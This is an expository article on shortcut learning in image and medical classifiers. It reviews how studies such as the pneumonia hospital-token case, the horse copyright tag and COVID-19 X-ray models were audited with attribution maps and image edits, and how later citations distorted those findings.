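None of these results required an explanation method. Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.6%).

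To see which parts of the image gave the hospital away, they used class activation maps. Unlike LIME, this method uses numbers from inside the network. The last image-processing layer divides the X-ray into a 7 × 7 grid, and for each of the 49 cells it holds a list of numbers that measure how strongly various learned patterns are present there. In the standard design, the network averages each number over the grid, multiplies it by a weight for the class in question, and adds up the results. A class activation map applies those weights to each cell separately:

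Y(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Xₖ(i, j) + b

Here Xₖ(i, j) is the strength of pattern k in the cell at row i and column j, wₖ is the weight of that pattern for the class, and b is a constant. Cells with high values contributed most to the class.

Zech and colleagues calculated this for all three hospitals in 100 NIH images and turned each cell's three values into probabilities. On average, 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. The corners were especially informative, but signs of the hospital appeared nearly everywhere in the images.

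The well-known pictures show only the cells that stood out from the rest in a few individual images. To make each picture, the researchers took each cell's value for NIH, subtracted its values for the other two hospitals, and then subtracted the average over the whole image. The brightest spot fell on the metal token that technicians place on the patient to show left or right. The token was therefore the strongest clue in those images, but the subtraction had hidden the many other cells that also pointed to NIH.

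The cell counts are imperfect evidence that the network could work without the token. Each cell in such a deep layer responds to a much larger area than the square it represents, so a cell over the lungs may still pick up information from the corner.

Cropping the image avoids this problem. In *When More is Less* (2023), Compton, Zhang and colleagues cropped X-rays from four public collections, including one from NIH, and trained networks to identify the source from the centre of the image alone. The networks were 99.4% accurate with a square of 128 × 128 pixels from images 224 pixels wide. They were still 73% accurate with 8 × 8 pixels, compared with 25% for guessing. A patch that small in the middle of the chest is very unlikely to contain a marker. Zech and colleagues suggest that the clues could include differences in how hospitals take, process and compress their images.

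### Heatmaps of the disease model

The token maps show how a network can recognise a hospital. They come from a different network, trained for a different task, so they can't show that the pneumonia model used the token. The figure's caption says only that models "can leverage" such features when they correlate with disease prevalence.

Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* includes some heatmaps from a disease-detection model. This model was trained only on NIH images, so it couldn't have learned to tell hospitals apart. Its heatmaps still highlighted side markers, the edges of the image and the word "PORTABLE", which some machines print on the film.

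One X-ray had a predicted pneumonia risk of 5%, a higher risk than 97.5% of the images in the collection. The map gave negative values to two of the most worrying parts of the suspicious area in the lower right lung, and the strongest positive contributions came from the bottom edge of the picture. In another X-ray, the visible sign of pneumonia in the upper right lung lowered the prediction, while the word "PORTABLE" and the side markers raised it. The maps for an enlarged heart were more reassuring because they highlighted the heart, though the markers again shifted the prediction up or down.

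Some evidence suggests that a pneumonia model used side markers, probably as a sign of which machine took the image, but this evidence is much weaker than that from the engineered datasets. The post shows only a few selected examples, and the NIH data don't record which X-rays were portable, so Zech couldn't check how well the cue predicted disease. The post also didn't include a test of the model with the markers covered.

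### How the token took over the story

Later papers usually describe the two networks as one. In probably the most influential version, Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model itself had learned to identify hospitals with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal token, and predicted pneumonia "without learning much about pneumonia at all". It was the other network that identified hospitals with near-perfect accuracy. The joint model had also learned a fair amount about pneumonia, since it scored 0.733 and 0.805 within the individual training hospitals, where identifying the hospital does not help.

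Later accounts moved further from the original study. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, cite Geirhos and colleagues for a model that relied on watermarks showing the hospital instead of on the lungs, although the original cue was a piece of metal on the patient. Delzer and Bender write that the model relied on hospital-specific markers rather than on lung disease. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, credit Zech and colleagues with showing "token-level shortcutting in pneumonia classifiers".

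Other summaries leave out the token but overstate the failure. Mahmood et al. (2021) write that the system "failed to generalize" to images from new hospitals, but its AUC in Indiana was 0.815. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) is among the more careful, mentioning a detector that could identify the hospital and did worse at external sites, but it still attributes the hospital recognition to the pneumonia detector.

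Zech's blog post may have contributed to the confusion. It says the pooled model learned to identify the hospital, which is a reasonable conclusion from the scores, and two sentences later it mentions the near-perfect accuracy of the hospital network. Cropping or covering the corners of each X-ray would leave signs of the hospital in the rest of the image, though anyone who takes the token as the whole explanation might expect it to fix the model.

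### Being able to recognise a hospital and using it

A network that can recognise a hospital doesn't necessarily use this to predict disease. Compton and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of their disease models. It identified the source of an X-ray almost perfectly, whereas the same features gave only 70–80% accuracy for the disease. This held even for models trained at a single hospital, where telling hospitals apart could not have helped during training.

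*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports a more extreme case in brain scans, where even the output of an untrained network revealed which site had taken a scan. The score for predicting the site from this output was 0.98, and 0.93 after the researchers removed the effects of the patients' age, sex and diagnosis.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi found the same gap in chest X-rays when they studied attention heads, components of an image network that determine how much each patch of the picture feeds into later steps. One head focused on text in the corner in 62% of 200 X-rays. Disabling it in a network that classified chest diseases changed 5% of the predictions, and images where the head had focused on the corner were no more affected than the others. Disabling two more heads as well changed 10%, again with no difference between the two groups of images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that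 other parts of the network must carry the same information. The results would fit equally well if the network detected the text but made little use of it.

Zech and colleagues found a similar case within Mount Sinai. They trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 5,805 inpatient and 449 emergency test images correctly. The researchers worked out why only after looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images had inverted colours and distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

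They present this as a warning that a model built for a single hospital can also have shortcuts, which is right in principle, but this shortcut helped very little. By the formula above, a model using only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, because the departments had fairly similar prevalences and almost all the images came from the wards. A model gains much from a cue only if the cue is both detectable and predictive, and the difference in prevalence between Mount Sinai and NIH was unusually large.

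### How much the shortcut hurt

In the natural data, the shortcut clearly inflated the pooled score, but it is much harder to show that it made the model worse at a new hospital. The joint model had the highest Indiana AUC of the three models, 0.815 against 0.756 and 0.725, and it did slightly better in Indiana than within either of its training hospitals. Its AUC fell from 0.931 on the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled test included many easy comparisons between hospitals, which are impossible in a test on Indiana alone.

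The joint model might have done even better without the shortcut. It was trained on more images than the other two models, and the benefit of those extra images could have outweighed the harm from the shortcut. The balanced dataset was far smaller than the natural one, so we can't use it to tell whether this happened.

Indiana is also a weak test because it has only 39 pneumonia cases among its 3,807 images. The joint model's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and overlaps those of both other models. With so few cases, the results also don't establish that the single-hospital models worked as well in Indiana as on images from their own hospitals, although the paper's abstract calls their performance there "equivalent". The NIH model's interval extends down to 0.644, which would be a drop of more than 0.1 from its result at NIH.

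The looser labels at Mount Sinai also complicate the comparison. The definition of pneumonia differed between hospitals, as did the patients and machines, so some of the accuracy a model lost at a new hospital may not have been due to shortcuts. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate these causes. They also didn't fix an analysis plan in advance, and they shrank the X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, which may have erased fine detail in the lungs and made other cues relatively more useful.

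Compton and colleagues later tested more directly whether adding a second hospital's data could do harm. Using their four collections and nine diagnostic labels, they compared models trained on images from one hospital with models trained on images from that hospital and a second. They tested both on images from the two hospitals, which should favour the model that had seen both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and reported the lowest of the four results rather than an average.

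Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%). With the total number of training images held constant, it did so in 51% of cases. The losses tended to be larger when the disease was rarer at the added hospital, and pneumonia was among the labels with the largest losses.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and fell for the rest, as expected if a model relied on the hospital. Part of the drop may have a simpler cause. Adding a hospital with little disease can lower all the predicted probabilities, which puts more patients below the cut-off used to calculate accuracy. Whatever the cause, worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was very low, with a median of 0.16.

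Compton and colleagues also repeated the comparison after removing images until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, much as in the balanced dataset of 2018. This improved 45 of the 47 harmed models, but only 33 of them then beat the model trained on one hospital's data. Pooling data can therefore make a model worse for some patients even when its average performance looks better. An overall AUC like the one in the 2018 study would not show this.

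An external test can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so a model that associates portable machines with pneumonia might do well wherever it is tested. Similarly, a model might identify collapsed lungs from chest drains, which show that the condition has already been treated. Such models would be of little use to a doctor who ordered the X-ray to make a diagnosis.

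## Audits of photo classifiers that nobody had rigged

LIME had exposed a shortcut nobody had planted, the newsgroup headers, but in text, where a list of influential words is easy to read. The best-known counterpart in photographs comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), in which Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photos in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that gathers statistics on small patches of texture and adds them up with learned weights. The other was a neural network that the team had adapted from one trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection.

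The two models did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks photos with horses above photos without them, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. These scores gave no reason to think that the models recognised horses in different ways.

### Passing the score backwards

The team compared the models using layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. LIME hides parts of a photo and records how the output changes. LRP instead starts from the output score and passes it back through the model's own calculations. Each unit in the model receives a share of the score, called its relevance, which LRP then divides among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

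Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j, and the inner sum runs over all the units k that feed into j. The procedure repeats layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

Suppose a "horse" score of 8 comes from two units that contributed 6 and 2. The first unit got five-sixths of its input from a corner of the photo and one-sixth from the horse, so LRP assigns 5 to the corner and 1 to the horse. The second unit got all its input from the horse, so the horse gets another 2. The map shows 5 for the corner and 3 for the horse, which add up to the original 8.

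The shares always add up to the score, but there are many ways to divide the score so that they do. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different kinds of layers. For the Fisher vector classifier, one rule spreads a patch's relevance evenly over all its pixels, which makes the maps coarse. Even though the total is correct, removing a region with a share of 5 won't necessarily lower the score by 5. Checking this requires changing the photo and running the model again.

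### The tag on the horse photos

For a typical horse photo, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was brightest over a small copyright tag in the lower left corner naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and they came from the same horse-themed website, but nobody had noticed the tag for almost a decade.

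To test whether the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, the team edited the tag out of a horse photo, and the classifier no longer detected a horse. The network's prediction hardly changed, which shows that the edit hadn't spoiled the picture of the horse. The team then pasted the tag onto a photo of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse.

These edits involved only a few photos, but the team also split the horse images in the test set by whether they had the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about as well on both. If photos from a single website were easier for some other reason, the network should have done better on them too.

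The other four-fifths of the horse photos had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised them some other way. Many showed riding competitions, and the maps highlighted the hurdles. For boats, the classifier relied on water at the bottom of the picture. When the researchers gave it a photo of a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane". Water goes with boats in the real world too, as it does with waterbirds, whereas the tag went with horses only in the data.

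Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one model relied on the tag. The Fisher vector classifier calculates separate statistics for eight areas of the picture, so training can give a single corner a lot of weight. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses. The two models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which reason matters more.

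### Sorting the maps into groups

The team first found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which is too slow for a large collection. So they developed SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which groups the maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. It makes an LRP map for every photo in a category, shrinks the maps to the same small size (20 × 20 in this study), and links each map to the ones most similar to it. It then sorts the maps into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

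The number of groups comes from the matrix L = D − W, where W has a 1 for each pair of linked maps and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal of D lists how many links each map has. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, a vector with a 1 for every map in one group and a 0 for every map in the other gives zero when multiplied by L. Each group has such a vector, so L has two eigenvalues of zero. A few stray links between the groups would raise one of these slightly above zero. The number of eigenvalues near zero before a jump therefore suggests how many distinct strategies the model uses.

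SpRAy grouped the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on the tag, one in upright photos and one in wide ones. SpRAy presumably separated these two because the tag fell in a different place on the grid. It compares maps by where the relevance falls, so it should work best for cues with a fixed position. Snow that appears in a different part of each picture would be harder to group.

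SpRAy also found that a small group of the neural network's aeroplane maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. This network had seemed the more sensible of the two models. It needed square inputs, so the team had filled the gaps above and below wide photos by repeating the outermost pixels. If the photo showed a plane in a clear sky, this produced smooth blue bands. The researchers had looked through maps for all 20 categories without noticing the padding's effect.

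They again tested the suspicion by changing the pictures. They mirrored the photo at its edges, cropped it to a square, or filled the gaps with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the "aeroplane" score of the aeroplane photos, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. In photos without aeroplanes, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score, especially at the top and bottom.

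The padding therefore affected the network's score, but the team doesn't report how many photos it caused the network to misclassify. They also say the network didn't mainly depend on the border to recognise aeroplanes. The horse tag was a much more serious flaw, since removing it could change the network's answer.

### A search through ImageNet

ImageNet's standard version has 1,000 categories, too many for anyone to study every map. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues searched every category with a method that needed about 45 seconds of human attention for each.

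For every training photo in a category, the team calculated the weighted pattern strengths that add up to the network's score, then used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most between photos. One combination corresponded to a bird feeder, which was fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photos. For each combination, a program adjusted a plain grey image to make the combination as strong as possible. If the result looked like a feeder without a bird and the network still confidently labeled it a hummingbird, the feeder was a likely shortcut.

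A researcher looked at the ten most suspicious combinations in each category, along with example photos and attribution maps. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 categories.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested these features with real photos that showed the cue without the object, which avoids the artificial look of edited pictures. Four networks labeled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks even labeled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a category for bees.

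The team then built a benchmark with 75 such photos for each of 100 features. They used the AUC to measure how well a model's probabilities separated real test photos of the category from these photos. ConvNeXt-L, a large network, averaged 0.803 when trained only on the standard ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on a larger version, in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, are categories of their own. A model built on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, scored 0.912 after training on about two billion pairs. In these models, all from 2022 or earlier, much more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

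The scores don't indicate how often a feeder would cause a model to mislabel a photo in ordinary use. The benchmark includes only photos that at least two of four reference networks had mislabeled, so it is a collection of hard cases and may favour models that differ from those four.

### Shortcuts that exist before the task

Many developers now start with a pretrained general-purpose model, often called a foundation model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. They then train a small classifier on those numbers for their specific task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, investigated whether the numbers could already be skewed towards spurious cues. A flaw at that stage could affect every classifier built on the model.

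There is no class score to explain at this point, so the team explained the similarity between two pictures. They measured it by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Their method, BiLRP, traces each number back to both pictures and combines the two maps:

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

Φₖ(x) is the k-th number for picture x, and ⊗ multiplies every share in one map by every share in the other. This gives a value for each pair of patches, one from each picture, that shows how much the pair contributed to the similarity.

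The researchers applied this to CLIP and to two models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, that learn by matching differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same photo. When CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar, the explanation highlighted a text logo in the corner of both pictures, while for the other two models it highlighted the trucks. For photos of fish, all three models' explanations highlighted the people in the picture instead of the fish. The team had noticed the same reliance on text in a version of CLIP adapted to X-rays.

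To test these findings, they trained simple classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added the logo to every truck photo. For the fish, they kept only photos with people in them and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and, for comparison, includes an ordinary network trained on labels.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
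|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck test is cleaner because its photos differed only in the logo. CLIP lost 4.5 percentage points and no other model lost more than 0.6, as expected from the explanations. The fish test replaced one set of photos with another, and even the ordinary network lost 2 points, so the photos with people may be harder. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, which is hard to explain that way. CLIP lost only 2.7 points although its explanations had highlighted human faces, so a cue can stand out in an explanation and still have little effect on accuracy.

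Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these shortcuts mainly to the training methods. Text in a picture often helps CLIP match the picture to a caption, and a person in the middle of a photo usually remains visible after the cropping that SimCLR and Barlow Twins use. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different pictures, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

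The team found another case in factory inspection, where a model learns from photos of flawless products and flags anything that looks different. LRP showed that a simple detector was partly responding to very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a higher-quality way of shrinking the photos, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector in its study gave right answers for wrong reasons in at least some cases.

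### Auditing searches for "person"

People also use CLIP and similar models to search photos with a typed query. When someone searches a collection of portraits for "person", every result is correct, so an accuracy score can't reveal a shortcut. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) audits such searches without attribution maps. A captioning model describes every photo in the collection, and a language model lists the things each caption mentions. The audit then compares how often each thing appears in the top results and in the whole collection.

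When an image–text model called AIMv2 was used to search face photos for "person", Asian women's share of the top results was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the collection. The excess was 16.9 points for Asian men and 12.3 for smiling faces. Researchers repeated the search in a second collection and could compare 15 associations across several models. Fourteen had the same direction as before, though some had become very weak, including one that shrank from 6.1 points to 0.4.

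The captions contain errors, but Parent and colleagues show that these needn't reverse the result. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile in a fraction α of the photos that have one and in a fraction β of those that don't. The measured difference is then

measured difference = (α − β) × true difference

on average, so it has the right sign whenever α is greater than β. This assumes that α and β are the same in the top results as in the rest of the collection. If the captioning model notices smiles more easily in sharp, front-facing photos, and the search model prefers such photos, the audit could report a preference for smiles that doesn't exist.

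A real excess of smiles doesn't prove that the smile itself moved a photo up the ranking. For the search "good", which also favoured smiling faces, the team removed the part of the model's representation associated with smiling. The share of smiling faces in the results then fell to roughly their share of the collection. This is closer to the test with the horse tag, although it changes the representation instead of the photo.

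### How common are shortcuts?

These audits show that shortcuts occur in widely used datasets and models, but their counts don't estimate how common shortcuts are. Neuhaus and colleagues found 322 spurious features in 233 ImageNet categories. They report that an earlier search, which used looser criteria and a different network, found 630 in 357 categories but missed the hummingbird feeder. Both searches could find only features that their methods picked out and a person then recognised as irrelevant. An audit that found no shortcuts would also be less likely to be published.

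Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) came closer to measuring how often shortcuts occur in *Concept Regions Matter*, which sorts a model's mistakes by cause. Their method divides a picture into groups of similar patches, blocks the model from using each group in turn, and records how much worse the picture then matches the predicted label. They compared the resulting maps with outlines of the object to decide whether the object or the background had caused each mistake.

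The background caused 9.1% of a standard CLIP model's mistakes on ImageNet, while 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang. The same audit also covered CounterAnimals, a benchmark that other researchers had built to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP got 32.1% of its easy photos and 46.6% of its hard ones wrong, but the background caused nearly the same share of the mistakes in both groups (6.2% and 7.3%). A drop in accuracy on photos with unusual backgrounds is therefore weak evidence of a background shortcut unless someone checks what caused the mistakes.

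The share of mistakes caused by the background depends heavily on the photos. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings each, the share rose to 15.6%. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with almost no change in some categories and drops of more than 50 points in others, though flaws in the edited pictures may account for part of this. When the researchers also made the objects smaller, the background caused between 28% and 51% of the mistakes across 18 models, including the biggest ones. This fits the earlier finding that networks favour larger features.

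Sorting mistakes this way assumes that a background patch contains only information about the background. *Where To Look?* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption by reporting that, in CLIP and six larger image–text models, the patches that most affected the output were only weakly related to the object's location. This may be because these networks pass information between patches, so a patch of grass may come to hold details of the animal next to it. Blocking that patch would also remove those details, and the method could then attribute a mistake to the background when the animal had caused it.

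The 9.1% could also understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds, because it covers only mistakes. In one example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. In the invented wolf collection, the snow rule classifies 95% of the photos correctly, so counting only its mistakes would leave out nearly every case in which it was used.

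## Audits of medical models

In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, both training hospitals had patients with and without the disease. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained X-ray classifiers on COVID-19 images from one source and COVID-free images from another, so every systematic difference between the sources also separated the two classes. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), using external tests, two kinds of explanation and edited X-rays.

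### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

The make-up of the data had made DeGrave and colleagues suspicious before they trained any models. To reproduce that make-up, they combined the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had also used, none of which showed COVID-19, with 408 images from GitHub-COVID, an online collection gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. About three quarters of the 408 showed COVID-19. The formula for the hospital-only model gives an AUC of nearly 1 for a network that could only tell these two sources apart.

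DeGrave and Janizek trained hundreds of their own models because the team could not simply test the published ones. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers tend to publish directions for building a model instead of the trained model, and that chance in training means the same directions can produce many different models. The results apply to a common way of building these models, not to any particular published one.

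They built a second dataset that they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. Both classes came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team published both. One hospital supplied 96,270 COVID-free X-rays, and several hospitals in the same regional system supplied 1,596 from patients with COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on the internal test and 0.76 on the Valencia images. Models trained on the Valencia images generalized no better, with 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the first dataset. The team describes the first drop as losing half of the model's performance. This is about right when measured from 0.5, the score for guessing, since 0.26 of the original 0.49 above that score remained. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where they worked, reported that accuracy fell by half,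 which makes the drop sound larger than it was.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop. One was that the network was too complex, but two simpler designs generalised no better. The other was that "COVID-19" meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers probably show clear signs of the disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have a normal-looking X-ray. The team retrained the Valencia models, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, a change well within the variation between training runs, so the difference in definitions explains at most a small part of the gap.

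### From heatmaps to edited X-rays

A lower external score can't identify the cue. For that, the team used an attribution method called expected gradients. It compares an X-ray x with reference X-rays x′, here the COVID-free training images, and gives each pixel i the share

φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average covers many references and values of α from 0 to 1. As α increases, the reference gradually blends into the X-ray. The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is how fast the model's output f changes with the brightness of pixel i. If a pixel's brightness is 0.9 in the X-ray and 0.4 in the reference, and the output rises by an average of 2 per unit of brightness during the blend, the pixel's share is (0.9 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.

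The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which suggests that the models had learned something about the disease. But they often highlighted arrows that authors had drawn on images for their papers, and the left–right markers, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, where radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions reflect how the patient stood and which way the X-ray beam passed through the chest.

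The second explanation method altered the images with a pair of networks, one trained to turn COVID-free X-rays into images that resembled the COVID-19 X-rays and one to do the reverse. The team trained two further networks to distinguish the converted images from real ones, and trained the first pair to produce images that these two would classify as real. An extra loss term penalised the first pair if converting an image and then converting it back didn't restore the original, which discouraged them from producing an image of a different patient.

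The conversions made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class, so the conversions had changed features that the classifiers used. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this result doesn't show which mattered.

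The strongest evidence came from editing one feature at a time. The team swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In another X-ray without COVID-19, they moved the shoulders into the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images. The table shows the model's outputs converted to probabilities of COVID-19.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-free X-ray, given the other image's marker | 0.0001% | 50% |
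| COVID-19 X-ray, given the other image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| COVID-free X-ray, shoulders moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the team repeated each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the COVID-19 X-ray's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the COVID-free X-ray's score more than the marker swap did. Four random swaps also had a larger effect than the shoulder edit.

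Changing the marker was therefore enough to move a prediction from a confident negative to a probability of about 50%. The opposite swap hardly changed the probability, so other features of that X-ray, perhaps including real signs of disease, also pointed to COVID-19. These figures come from three images. They show that the models could respond strongly to markers and positioning, but not how many diagnoses depended on them.

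In this audit, the explanations narrowed down a suspicion the team already had. The team knew that the sources differed somehow and could have tried thousands of edits, but the maps helped it choose which ones were worth making.

### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

Some shortcuts might work in both datasets and so contribute to the external AUC of 0.76 as well. DeGrave and colleagues name the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as candidates, because networks could recognise both almost perfectly, even in external images.

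The reported totals suggest that neither patient sex nor beam direction helped the models much. Women accounted for 44% of the NIH images and 36% of the GitHub-COVID images in the first dataset, and for 51% and 43% of the images from the two Valencia sources in the second. A model that guessed from sex alone would have an AUC of only about 0.54 in either dataset. Front-to-back X-rays were more common in the COVID-free source in the first dataset (40% against 26%), but in the Valencia data they were far more common among patients with COVID-19 (58% against 5%). A model that learned this cue from one dataset would therefore have done worse on the other.

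The position of the shoulders is a better candidate, because it differed between the classes similarly in both datasets. The team concludes that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, because only about half of the first model's advantage over guessing remained in the external test, and even a small contribution from positioning would leave less than half for real signs. However, the team did not measure that contribution.

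Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) reported more extreme results in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, for which they trained models to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They note that many earlier models were trained on COVID-19 images of adults and comparison images of children aged one to five, so the size of the ribcage was enough to tell the classes apart. They avoided this problem and also cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which removed much of the text and many of the markers. Even so, a model trained on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images had an AUC of 1.00 on images from its training sources and 0.38 on images from other sources.

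A score of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so some feature that appeared with COVID-19 in the training data probably appeared with other pneumonia in the new data. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried an attribution map on a few X-rays, but the results were inconclusive, so their evidence for a shortcut comes only from the scores.

*A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a model that did not fail in this way. It scored about the same on three outside datasets as on later patients from its own source.

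| Model | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues, NIH and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| DeGrave and colleagues, Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, Germany and NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Ben Ahmed and colleagues, Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model* | 0.82 | 0.79–0.82 |

The model whose performance held up had by far the lowest internal score, and it missed about half of the COVID-19 cases at its standard threshold. An AUC of around 0.8 may be close to the best possible from X-rays, because the infection often leaves the lungs looking normal, so a score near 1 should have been a warning in itself.

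How people assembled the data probably explains much of the difference. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 collections using networks that each look for one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, that property could serve as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the images in COVIDx, a popular collection put together by computer scientists. Neither did in the other three collections, which medical professionals had curated. Those three have the same names as the outside datasets in the table's last row.

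These failures probably harmed few patients. The Allen School reported that several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. The team nevertheless argued that developers should have to explain a model's predictions before anyone uses it on patients.

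### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Another well-known pneumonia model, easily confused with the one Zech and colleagues studied, used patient records instead of X-rays. It predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The misleading cue was a history of asthma, which lowered the predicted risk.

Researchers trained several kinds of model on the same records. Neural networks were the most accurate, though on one dataset they outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02. One of the less accurate methods produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. This surprised the researchers because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

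Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), a Microsoft researcher who worked on the project, explains that this was because people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and because doctors considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care.

Some invented numbers show why such a model would be dangerous. Suppose 10% of all pneumonia patients die, and people with asthma have a 20% risk if they are treated at home but a 5% risk in intensive care. If 95% of them go to intensive care, their overall death rate is

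0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 6%

A perfectly accurate model would therefore put the risk for patients with asthma at 6%, below average. If the hospital sent them home on that basis, their risk would rise to 20%. The model estimates how likely these patients are to die given the care they usually receive, but a doctor deciding who can safely go home needs to know how likely they are to die without that care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, their risk is lower "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively".

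Testing the model at other hospitals probably wouldn't have revealed the problem. Doctors there also take asthma seriously, so the prediction would have been accurate until someone used it to decide on care. A direct experiment would mean withholding intensive care from people who need it, which Caruana considers unethical. The explanation therefore rests on medical knowledge about how doctors treat asthma.

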